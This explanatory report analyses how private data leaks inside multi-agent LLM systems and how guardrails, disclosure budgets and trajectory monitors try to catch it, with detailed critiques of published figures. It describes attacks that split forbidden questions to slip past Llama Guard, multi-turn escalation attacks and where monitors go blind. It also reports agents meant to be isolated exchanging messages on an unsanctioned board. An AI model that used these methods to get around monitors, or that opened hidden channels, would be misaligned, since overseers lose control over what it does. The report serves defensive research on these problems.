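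A filter that reads the scheduling agent's whole transcript would do no better, because the transcript contains the leaving date but no rule. Schneider's one-bit monitor has the same problem if each agent has its own bit. The HR agent's bit changes to 1 when that agent opens the record, but the scheduling agent never opens it, so its bit is still 0 when it sends the email. The system has to pass the bit on with the message or keep a single monitoring record for all the agents.

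The HR agent could also have prevented the leak by sending only its first sentence, which was all the scheduling agent needed.

### Channels without a filter

A filter checks only the channels where a developer has placed it. According to OpenAI's documentation for agent developers, its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. In a chain of three agents, neither kind would check what the middle agent reads or writes. Guardrails on tools cover only the tools the developer attaches them to.

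*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data passes through internal channels. Its 1,000 tasks covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration, and half included an attack. A typical task came with 29 private fields, of which the agents needed three. Each of five models did the tasks both as a single agent and as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. A run counted as a leak if at least one private field appeared where the task didn't require it.

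| Where the data appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work made the final output cleaner, although El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the pair's more structured prompts may explain some of this. But in 41.7% of runs, the final output was clean even though private data had passed between the agents or into memory. This figure is a share of all runs, including those with no leak, though El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that a check on outputs would miss. Of the 68.9% of runs that leaked somewhere, about 61% had a clean output (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

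These figures measure over-sharing inside a system, whether or not the data reached an outsider. The HR agent's message would count as a leak even if the scheduling agent had told the client only that Priya was busy. *AgentLeak* is also inconsistent about what counts as a leak. One passage allows agents to share the fields a task needs, but another rules out sharing any private fields between agents, so the 68.8% may include some necessary sharing.

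The rate also varies with the set-up. In a separate test of four popular frameworks for building agents, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. In the main test, messages leaked in 69.3% of harmless runs and 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks, which contradicts El Yagoubi and colleagues' explanation that the attacks caused the main test's higher rate. The rate also depended on the model, ranging from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. All five models tested are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

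In a comparison of defences on a smaller set of harmless tasks, a filter on final outputs reduced leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1%, but leaks through internal channels stayed at 31%. Llama Guard reduced output leaks to 6% and internal leaks only to 30%. Both filters were in the wrong place to catch the internal leaks, so adding memory wouldn't have helped.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that checked messages between agents and writes to memory. In 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The prototype masked every private field that wasn't on the list permitted for that task and channel. With such a list, even a stateless check can work. But experts had prepared these lists in advance. A company's agents receive new tasks all day, and working out what each one requires may require the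 user's request and much of the history.

Moving an ordinary pattern filter to the internal channels would still miss most leaks. On 1,000 test passages, patterns and planted markers together found 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model to judge meaning raised this to 93%.

A company's list of channels may also be incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of a hacking incident, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

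### Summaries that keep the fact and drop the rule

The HR agent passed on Priya's leaving date without the restriction on it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when nobody is attacking the system. They wrote 36 short scenarios in areas such as scheduling, HR and medical administration. Each scenario contains facts that the next agent needs, a sensitive detail that it doesn't need, and rules such as "do not include this in the final report".

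A model then wrote the handoff in one of five ways:

- a free summary
- a short summary
- a summary with an instruction to keep the restrictions
- a template that separates facts from private context
- a structured form with a field for each kind of information

In a further test, Wang and colleagues limited the handoff to 40 or 25 words.

A second model scored each rule as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). The survival score for a handoff is the average over its rules:

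σ_b = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) ÷ n

If one of two rules came through in different words and the other disappeared, the score would be (0.75 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.375. Wang and colleagues scored the necessary facts the same way.

| Model | Rules, five ordinary formats | Facts, five ordinary formats | Rules, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
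| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Most rules survived without a tight word limit. With a limit of 25 words, 25% to 39% of the rules disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the necessary facts did.

Some kinds of rule survived much better than others. At 25 words, limits on who may receive a fact scored about 0.81 for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Notes about where a fact came from, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored 0.29 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for DeepSeek. An "HR only" label would therefore have had a fairly good chance of surviving, but "Priya mentioned in confidence that she's leaving" would probably have lost "in confidence".

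The scenarios average 29 words, and a real agent has to condense far more. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 493 records of agents' work from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by other researchers. In short summaries of these records, rules scored 0.28 and facts 0.95. These records are also partly synthetic, so the rate in deployed systems remains unknown.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treat rules as background and facts as substance. To test this, they relabelled the same rules as instructions instead of context, but that had little effect on how many survived.

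### How clear the rule has to be

A rule can be passed on in a handoff and still be too vague to prevent a leak. To test this, Wang and colleagues put the sensitive detail in every handoff and changed only the wording of the rule. The next agent then wrote something for an audience that shouldn't learn the detail. Each figure below is the number of leaks in 48 outputs, from 12 scenarios with four kinds of request.

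| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A polite request not to disclose the detail | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that the detail is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Leaks fell most when the rule identified what to withhold, even if it was phrased as a polite request. These counts cover only listed phrases and their known variants. A model that judged the outputs by meaning found more leaks, including 44 for GPT-5-mini with "use discretion", but leaks still fell just as sharply once the rule identified what to withhold.

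An agent is also unlikely to add a missing rule. In 40 handoffs written from neutral prompts, the model added a restriction on the sensitive detail only three times.

Wang and colleagues also tested a single agent that received the original conversation, including its rules, with no handoff. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. In a matched test with two agents and an explicit rule in the handoff, GPT-5-mini leaked in two outputs and DeepSeek in one. A handoff that states the rule clearly can be safer than a single agent with the full history, so a company can't rely only on giving every agent the whole transcript to prevent leaks.

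### Prompts, redaction and audience fields

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to stop the leaks. The first relied on prompts alone. For each of 12 scenarios, a model wrote six handoffs under different instructions or formats. The next agent then used each handoff to answer four kinds of request, giving 288 outputs per model. GPT-5-mini leaked in 58 of them (20%) and DeepSeek in 42 (15%).

The instruction to preserve restrictions didn't reduce leaks. After a free summary, GPT-5-mini leaked in eight of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in nine. With the instruction, each leaked in 10. Telling the models to include as little as possible eliminated DeepSeek's leaks but left GPT-5-mini's at eight.

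The second method, redaction, used a program to delete each scenario's forbidden phrases and their listed variants from the handoff before the next agent saw it. Leaks of those phrases fell to 0 of 288 for both models. That result was almost guaranteed, because the leak detector also searched for listed phrases, which the next agent no longer had.

Paraphrased disclosures remained. One output no longer contained "lost their job" but included an instruction not to share the person's "employment status or related details", which gives away much of the secret. A model that judged meaning flagged 31 of GPT-5-mini's outputs (11%) and 39 of DeepSeek's (14%), but it tended to overcount leaks in redacted text. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to human judgments. Two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 outputs (8%) contained a leak and disagreed about another 27. If all 27 were leaks, the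 rate would be 28%.

In the third method, each fact in the handoff had a field listing the audiences allowed to receive it. For sensitive facts, this list was empty. The next agent was told to mention a fact only if the intended reader was on its list. Priya's leaving date would have arrived with a field that excluded clients.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
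| Correct audience fields | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Sensitive detail with no rule (control) | 43 of 48 | 39 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Audience fields with the permissions reversed | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 35 of 48 |

Wang and colleagues report zero leaks for their two primary models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, and compare this with a control figure of 36 of 48. That figure is from Qwen, so the comparison understates the improvement for the two primary models, whose own control figures were higher. In a repeat of the test, DeepSeek leaked once. The counts include only listed phrases and their variants, so a count of zero doesn't rule out a paraphrased leak.

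Wang and colleagues call this condition an upper bound because they filled in the audience fields by hand, using the correct answers from their dataset. A deployed system would have to work out the audience for each fact from the conversation, and it would make mistakes. When they introduced errors into 5% of the fields, GPT-5-mini leaked in two of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in three. With errors in 30%, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 and DeepSeek in 15, and both models completed fewer tasks because some errors hid facts they needed.

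The format of a rule may matter less than its content. In the same tests, an explicit rule in ordinary prose led to no leaks with GPT-5-mini and one each with DeepSeek and Qwen, about as few as with the fields. The advantage of a field is that software can check it, but these tests relied on the model to obey it.

### Shared memory

Agents may also pass information through a shared memory. Suppose the scheduling agent saves the note "Priya leaves 30 April" to it. A week later, a sales agent retrieves the note while writing to another client. No handoff message connects the two agents, and a monitor that starts fresh with each session has no record that the date came from HR.

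In *AgentLeak*, private data reached the shared memory in almost half of the runs, but all of those runs also leaked through a message or the final output. Also checking memory would not have found any more leaking runs. But each run covered a single task, so the result doesn't measure what an agent might retrieve in a later session.

Wang and colleagues tested chains of three handoffs between agents. When each agent could recall only part of the stored material, the score for how well rules survived fell by 0.38 between the first and third handoffs for GPT-5-mini and by 0.28 for DeepSeek. The test used only 12 scenarios, so the true losses could be much smaller or larger. When the agents could read everything, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

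Leaks in final outputs didn't rise steadily along the chain, because later handoffs sometimes dropped both the sensitive fact and the rule that covered it. A company that counted only those leaks might conclude that its rules were surviving the handoffs when the agents had failed to pass on the facts.

### Facts divided among agents

Agents can also together reveal a secret that none of them holds alone. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a company where one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questions all three could discover that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has been buying products to monitor his heart. This is another case of the aggregation problem, but here each agent receives only some of the questions.

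Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios in which a questioner had to combine answers from several agents. Each scenario had a sensitive version and a harmless one. They gave the questioner a correct plan for what to ask, so the leak rates are close to the worst case. A real attacker would first have to work out which agents held the pieces.

Six defences were tested. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive cases in which the questioner failed to learn the secret, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

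| What each agent used to decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Its data and a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The same, with its own past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| The same, with an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
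| Several votes by one agent, using its own history | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Votes by all the agents, using a shared history | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The first row suggests that Qwen and Gemini weren't protecting the secrets at all. The questioner failed to learn 31.1% of the secrets from Qwen, so it learned 68.9%, the same rate at which harmless tasks succeeded. Gemini's figures also match. The apparent blocks may be ordinary failures to complete a multi-step task.

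Giving each agent a record of the questions it had been asked clearly helped only GPT-5, which stopped 92.1% of the sensitive cases, up from 75.9%. The changes for the other two models are small enough to be chance. Each agent's record is also incomplete by design, because it leaves out what the questioner asked the other agents.

The last two rows come closest to testing a shared record. In both, a single vote to block was enough to refuse the question, but only the voters in the last row knew what the questioner had asked the other agents. Voters with this shared history stopped fewer leaks for Qwen and Gemini but more for GPT-5. Harmless tasks succeeded more often for all three, by 13 percentage points for Qwen, nine for Gemini and less than one for GPT-5. The shared history may have helped the agents recognise harmless questions, but the voters also differed between the two rows, so it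 may not account for the whole effect.

Sharing the history also weakens privacy, because it copies each agent's answers to all the others, including agents that don't need them for their work. *AgentLeak* would count that as a leak.

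## Keeping a running score for the session

To track what has gone out, a system can keep a running total and check it before each release. It doesn't have to copy every answer to every agent.

### Counters and disclosure budgets

The simplest total is a count of the distinct sensitive records that each recipient has received. If R₁ is the set of records in the first message to a recipient, R₂ the set in the second, and so on, the count after t messages is:

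N = |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_t|

The monitor blocks any message that would take N past a limit. Because the formula takes the union of the sets, a customer who asks for the same bill five times adds only one to the count. The monitor needs a stable identifier for each record, such as a customer number, so a message that describes a customer without one adds nothing to the count.

This would stop the agent that sent 100 customer records one at a time, but it gives a postcode the same weight as a diagnosis. *PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that get help with planning from a cloud model, assigns each field a cost based on how much it helps to identify the object it describes. The running total for an object o is:

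B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o)

Each Δ is the combined score of the fields that a turn discloses for the first time. A gatekeeper blocks any release that would take the total over the object's limit. *PlanTwin* offers this as a practical rule and doesn't claim that it bounds what a recipient could infer.

*MNC* (2026) sets one limit for each release and another for the total. Its ledger counts only what the agent sends, so a rejected draft doesn't add to the total. *MNC* also checks the recipient, the purpose and the permitted fields. In its example, an agent arranging a meeting may tell the coordinator only whether a time is possible and which time it has chosen. With that rule, the HR agent couldn't have passed on Priya's leaving date, however far the total was below its limit.

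Database researchers worked on the same problem decades ago. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton warned that users could infer new information from the answers to a series of questions. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes a common defence in which the database refuses a query that, combined with earlier ones, isolates too small a group. The same check would have withheld the start year of the employee who complained.

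However, a refusal can also reveal information. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a university lecture, gives the example of a database that must not reveal any individual's value. A user asks for the sum of three values and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three and is refused. Answering would reveal an individual's value only if all three were 5, because otherwise the user couldn't tell whose value was the largest. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three values are 5.

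*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a solution in which the auditor decides whether to refuse using only the questions so far and the answers already given, without looking at the true answer to the new question. The user could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing about the data. In Shmatikov's example, the auditor would refuse to give the largest value even if the three values were 2, 4 and 9.

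An HR agent that followed this principle would refuse to give the start year whenever at least one possible year would narrow the group too far, so it would withhold many harmless answers. If it refused only when the true year was rare, the manager could infer from the refusal that few people in the department started when the author did.

### What a limit on leakage costs

A count of records or fields doesn't measure how much somebody has learned. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the change in a questioner's belief in the correct answer:

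leakage = p_after × ln(p_after ÷ p_before)

Suppose a certain colleague did write the complaint. The manager initially puts the chance of this at 10%, and the agent's answers raise it to 90%. The leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only about 0.02, because the manager still has little reason to suspect the colleague.

Glukhov and colleagues then limit the expected leakage from any one answer to ε, whatever the question and whatever the questioner believed beforehand. They prove that over k answers:

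total expected leakage ≤ k × ε + D

D accounts for dependence between the answers, and it is zero under some conditions, such as when the model's outputs are deterministic. When D is zero, a provider limits the total by dividing the cap by the number of questions it allows.

This defence limits a cumulative leak without memory. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the questioner can start a new conversation for each question, so the defence can't use earlier questions. It avoids the two-trajectory problem by accepting one of the two errors, and it withholds a great many harmless answers.

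One such defence is randomised response. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. If the most revealing answer would leak L, then t can be at most ε ÷ L. The model's usefulness to honest users falls to a fraction t of its original level.

Suppose L is 2, as in the manager's case, and the provider wants to cap the total at 0.2 over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.002 and t is 0.001, so an honest user gets a real answer to one question in 1,000. The cap also applies only to the average. Someone who asks for the secret outright 100 times still has about a 10% chance of getting all of it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

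Other defences may be less wasteful, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that meets the bound can be very useful to an honest user only if what that user wants to know differs from the forbidden knowledge.

Glukhov and colleagues tested attacks, not this defence. In their experiments, a small model split dangerous biology and chemistry questions into harmless-looking parts, put them to a larger model and combined the answers. The researchers chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flags when they are asked directly, and used the same guard to check every prompt and reply. An attack typically took six exchanges, but the guard raised only 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack on average. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, the leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak.

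A system that kept a record of its earlier answers wouldn't have to divide the budget in advance. It could answer normally until the total approached the cap, and a harmless conversation would use none of the budget. But it would have to recognise the same questioner across conversations and estimate what each answer taught them, which depends on what they already believed, and the system can't observe that.

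### Drift, accumulation and compliance

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) call the gradual build-up of harm "conversational risk accumulation". Their framework updates three signals after every turn, all of which a program can calculate from the transcript.

The first is drift, the distance between the user's original purpose and a summary of the conversation so far. The program converts both into embeddings, e₀ and e_t, and compares their directions:

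S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t)

S₁ is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Drift can be a sign that a conversation about holiday policy has turned to one employee's movements, but people also change the subject for innocent reasons.

The second signal, accumulation, is the closest to a disclosure budget. The program lists the people, organisations and places in the model's replies and records which attributes of each the model has disclosed. Each attribute has a weight that depends on its sensitivity: 0.05 for public, 0.10 for internal, 0.20 for confidential and 0.35 for restricted. The index is:

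S₂ = Σ (w × a²) ÷ Σ w_max

For each person or other entity, w is the total weight of the attributes disclosed so far, w_max is the total weight of all its attributes, and a is the share of its attributes disclosed. Squaring a makes the index rise faster as a profile nears completion.

The third signal tracks whether the model is refusing less often. The program marks each recent reply as a refusal (1) or not (0), fits a straight line through the marks and reverses the sign of its slope:

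S₃ = −slope

If the model refuses three times and then complies three times, S₃ is about 0.26. (Mishra and colleagues also define the marks the other way round in one passage, which would make the signal fall as the model became more compliant.)

The default composite score combines the signals with fixed weights:

score = 0.35 × (S₁ ÷ 2) + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

Here σ is the function that converts a classifier's logit into a score between 0 and 1, and κ controls how strongly it responds to a change in refusals. The default warning levels are 0.20 for the accumulation index and 0.45 for the composite.

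### The index for one person

Suppose an agent reveals six attributes of one employee, one per turn, and the company has rated their sensitivity as shown.

| Attribute disclosed | Weight | Total weight so far | Share of attributes, squared | Accumulation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Employer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Role | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
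| Location | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Schedule | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Private contact details | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the fourth disclosure, the index is (0.40 ÷ 0.95) × (4/6)² ≈ 0.19, just below the warning level of 0.20. The fifth raises it to 0.44. A system that calculates the index before sending a reply can withhold the schedule, but the recipient already has the employee's location.

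The composite triggers a warning later. If S₁ is 0.4 and the model's refusal rate hasn't changed, the composite is about 0.37 after the fifth disclosure and 0.62 after the sixth, so it crosses 0.45 only when the profile is complete.

The order of disclosure also matters. If the agent gives out the private contact details first, the index is only 0.01, because one attribute out of six is a small share. The three most sensitive attributes together score 0.197, still below the warning level, so a company would need a separate, stateless rule for any attribute that is too sensitive to disclose even once.

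Mentioning other people lowers the index too. If the agent discloses all six attributes of one employee and only the names of nine others, the denominator grows tenfold and the index falls from 1 to about 0.10. Mishra and colleagues say the index can't fall as long as every turn discloses something new, but that holds only if the list of people is fixed from the start. Using the highest score for any one person would avoid the problem.

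The compliance signal also has a problem with its default warning level, which is 0.35. If that level applies to the converted value, σ(S₃), an ordinary conversation triggers a warning, because S₃ is 0 when refusals are steady and σ(0) is 0.5. If it applies to S₃ itself, the signal can't reach 0.35 once the default six-turn window is full, because the steepest possible decline is about 0.26.

### A scorer that learns from whole conversations

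Fixed weights can't express a rule such as "drift matters more when accumulation is also rising". Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals. After each turn, it takes eight numbers as input: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and a risk score from an ordinary single-turn filter. It uses them to update an internal state of 128 numbers, from which it calculates the risk for the session. This state is its only record of earlier turns, so it doesn't need to process them again.

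During training, every turn is given the label of its whole session, and later turns count for more. The network could then learn a shortcut, such as counting turns if harmful sessions were longer. To discourage this, a second component is trained to predict the session's length from the network's internal state, and the network is trained to make that prediction harder. A variant called CRA-Net DA does the same for the type of attack.

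In CoSafe, a public set of conversations with models, a program can perfectly separate the examples of gradual escalation from the comparison examples just by counting user turns. All 750 escalation examples have three user turns, and all 1,050 comparison examples have one.

Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark of eight-turn conversations to avoid this. It has five families of attack, each with 200 harmful sessions and 200 harmless "twins" on similar topics. They generated the sessions from templates, which GPT-4o-mini reworded to add variety.

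The metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The default fixed-weight score reached 0.523 on all five families combined, only slightly above chance, but its performance varied widely between families.

| Family | What happens over the session | Fixed weights | CRA-Net, family in its training data | CRA-Net, family left out |
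|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | The user splits a forbidden request into harmless questions | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Conditioning | The user gradually wears down the model's refusals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aggregation | The user collects harmless facts about one target | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Persona | The user makes a harmful request inside an established role-play | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
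| Context stuffing | The user surrounds a harmful request with long, unrelated text | 0.26 | 1.00 or 0.97, depending on the version | 0.64 |

The two figures for context stuffing are for CRA-Net without and with the length correction, in that order. The other CRA-Net figures include the correction.

Only the aggregation family is about disclosing information, and the fixed-weight score did worse than chance on it, partly because of a flaw in the benchmark. The harmless twins discuss public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The program finds more names and places in them than in the harmful sessions about fictional people, so it records more "disclosure" in the harmless sessions.

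The same flaw makes CRA-Net's 0.97 hard to interpret. If harmless sessions reliably contain more names, a trained network can score well by flagging sessions with few names. That shortcut would be useless in a company where the harmless conversations aren't about famous scientists.

When Mishra and colleagues reworded the session templates in an earlier version of the benchmark with three families, CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, which suggests that it had also partly memorised phrases. CRA-Net DA scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded sessions.

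Neither network detected unfamiliar attacks well. When each attack family was left out of training in turn, the average AUROC on the omitted family was 0.628 for CRA-Net and 0.647 for CRA-Net DA, so Mishra and colleagues don't claim that either works as a general guardrail.

### Human-written attacks and ordinary chats

Mishra and colleagues also tested the running scorers and the two guard models on the 750 human-written escalating conversations from CoSafe and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. Each conversation had three user turns. The scorers had been trained only on the synthetic benchmark, and the guard models read the full transcript.

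| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 |

The harmful and harmless conversations come from different collections, so a detector could separate them by style or subject without recognising danger. The fixed-weight score's AUROC of 0.063 suggests that this is easy. The score ranked the two groups the wrong way round in about 94% of pairs, so reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.937, higher than either trained network scored. Mishra and colleagues also don't give separate results for attacks that seek private data, so the test provides little evidence about DLP.

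A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. With the threshold set on its synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks would flag 16% of the harmless chats.

CRA-Net DA was very sensitive to the threshold. At 0.476, it flagged all of 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT conversations, and at 0.492 it flagged none. Mishra and colleagues recommend 0.492 and report that it catches every attack in their synthetic test. But they chose it using the same 1,000 conversations, so it might raise false alarms on new ones. They also report that the lower threshold caught only 90% of the attacks. That can't be right if both thresholds were tested on the same sessions, because raising a threshold never catches more attacks.

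Qwen3Guard's lead suggests that rereading the transcript works better than condensing it into a few signals, though the same caution about the two collections applies. Llama Guard also read the transcript and did much worse, so the choice of model matters too.

The main argument for the running score is that it takes little computation. CRA-Net itself takes only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but calculating the three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn at that length and 1,743 at 128 turns, because the program recalculates them over the whole conversation each time. In the same timing test, Llama Guard read an eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. Mishra and colleagues say Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds, but their timing results don't include a measurement for it.

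For agents, they suggest treating each tool call as a turn and recording which files, tables and fields the agent has used. The compliance signal could then track whether the agent is gaining access to more sensitive systems. They haven't tested this on records of agents' work.

### Choosing whose total to keep

Every running total needs a key that determines which events the system adds together. The table gives an example of what each common key would miss and what it might block unnecessarily.

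| Key | A leak it could miss | Harmless work it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A manager asks for one fact in each of four conversations | A long review of one employee's file |
| User | Four managers each ask for one fact and compare answers | A payroll clerk handles hundreds of records |
| Task | Agents release related facts while working on separate tasks | An agent sends 100 customers their own bills |
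| Recipient | One person collects records through several addresses | An accountant receives the full payroll every month |

An agent's user and the recipient of its messages are often different people. When a clerk asks an agent to email a supplier, only a running total kept for the supplier measures what the supplier has learned. A total kept for the clerk is better for detecting that somebody is misusing the agent to send data to many places.

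A ledger keyed to the task can cover several agents. If the HR agent and the scheduling agent record their disclosures in the same ledger, neither has to receive the other's transcript. The system has to pass a task identifier with each handoff so that both agents' disclosures are recorded under the same task.

Colluders can evade any running total that counts their activity separately. *The future of statistical disclosure control* lists collusion as one of the two main problems with restricting database queries, along with the computing needed to track past queries. A company could keep several totals and block a release if any of them is too high, but each extra total is another source of false alarms.

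### When a total should decay

A total that never falls will eventually block a customer who has used the same service for years. One remedy is to reduce the old total before adding each new disclosure:

B_t = λ × B_{t−1} + Δ_t

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value makes the total decay faster. Suppose the limit is ten records and the total halves every week. If an agent sends one new record to the same recipient every two days, the total levels off at about 5.6, so the system never blocks anything and about 180 records leave in a year.

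Whether a score should decay over time depends on what it measures. A recipient who learned a customer's diagnosis in March still knows it in June, so time alone is no reason to reduce a disclosure total. Removing an item is reasonable once it is no longer sensitive, such as the roof budget after the council publishes it. Drift and compliance scores measure recent behaviour, so they can decay without understating what somebody knows.

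For long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting old attributes decay and keeping only the highest-risk entities and any mentioned recently. They acknowledge that this could miss an entity that reappears after a long gap. They also recommend waiting for a sustained period of low risk before lifting a restriction, so that one harmless turn doesn't end it.

Some evidence suggests that long memory would help less than one might expect. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed disclosures between agents over 20 turns. In the channels it classed as behavioural, 311 of 970 trajectories disclosed a protected value, and 60.5% of the first disclosures came between turns 1 and 3. It found no evidence of sustained accumulation. A running score has little time to build up by turn 3, so checking each message may matter more for such leaks.

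But another 22% of first disclosures came between turns 10 and 20. Counting only the first time an agent discloses a protected value also misses secrets that can be inferred from several individually harmless facts, and detecting those is the main reason to keep a running total.

In that study, agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm it, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% of other turns. A detector might recognise a request for confirmation from a single message, but it would need to know which value was secret.

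### Sensitive data in the monitor

A monitor that tracks disclosures can itself become a target. The accumulation index requires a list of which attributes the model has revealed about each person. If the list stores the attributes' values as well as their names, anyone who steals it gets complete profiles without querying the agent.

Such a record can be revealing. *EP-Mem* (2026), a memory design for agents that deal with several people, extracts from each session who received which information and whether they were told the truth or a cover story. If the company had told Priya's client that she was on a training course in May, the record would contain both the real reason and the lie.

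The monitor often doesn't need to store the data the agent disclosed. To calculate the accumulation index, it only has to record that the agent disclosed an employee's schedule, not the schedule itself. A record counter can store hashes of customer numbers and still recognise repeats. However, there are few enough possible customer numbers that a thief with both the hashes and the salt or key could hash them all and find the matches, so the company should store the salt or key separately from the hashes.

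Logs and alerts need the same care. Mishra and colleagues propose that each warning come with a certificate explaining it to users, operators or auditors. Their sample certificate names "Project Orion" and labels it confidential, so the warning could reveal the project to a user who wasn't supposed to know about it.

The hardest setting to choose is how long to keep records. A monitor that deletes them when the session ends can't connect the manager's four conversations, but keeping them for a year builds up a sensitive history of employees and customers. A company can shorten the period for most data by giving each item an expiry date when it first records the disclosure, as *MNC* does for permissions. Some data, such as a diagnosis, stays sensitive indefinitely, so the company has to decide over how many years it wants to be able to detect a slow leak.

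## Monitors that read the whole trajectory

A running score can only react to what its few numbers measure. Another design gives the record itself to a second model, the monitor, which judges the agent's next step.

In the earlier example of the council's roof repair, the agent has opened the confidential estimate and drafted an email to the building firm. Before the program sends the email, the monitor reads the council's policy, the firm's request, everything the agent has done so far and the draft. It allows the email, pauses the session or escalates the case to a member of staff. When the agent proposes its next action, the program repeats the check with a slightly longer record.

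This monitor has the information to distinguish the roof email from the identical playground email. It reads the email's text as well as the record of which files the agent opened, so it could also allow an email about a meeting time, which Schneider's one-bit rule would block. But a model may overlook a file read or misjudge its importance, while the one-bit rule works whenever the system records the read and recognises the attempt to send.

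To prevent a leak, a monitor has to check each action before the agent takes it. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues train a guard to judge each tool call before the agent's program runs it.

### The cost of rereading

If each of n steps adds s tokens to the record, a monitor that rereads everything at every step processes this many tokens:

s + 2s + 3s + … + ns = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

The total number of tokens the monitor reads therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that the average record in ATBench, a set of agent records for testing monitors, has nine turns and about 3,950 tokens, or roughly 440 per turn. A monitor that reread the record after each turn would process about 20,000 tokens, five times the record's length. At the same rate, a 200-step record would contain 88,000 tokens, and the monitor would process 8.8 million.

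| Design, for 200 steps of 440 tokens | Tokens the monitor reads |
|---|---|
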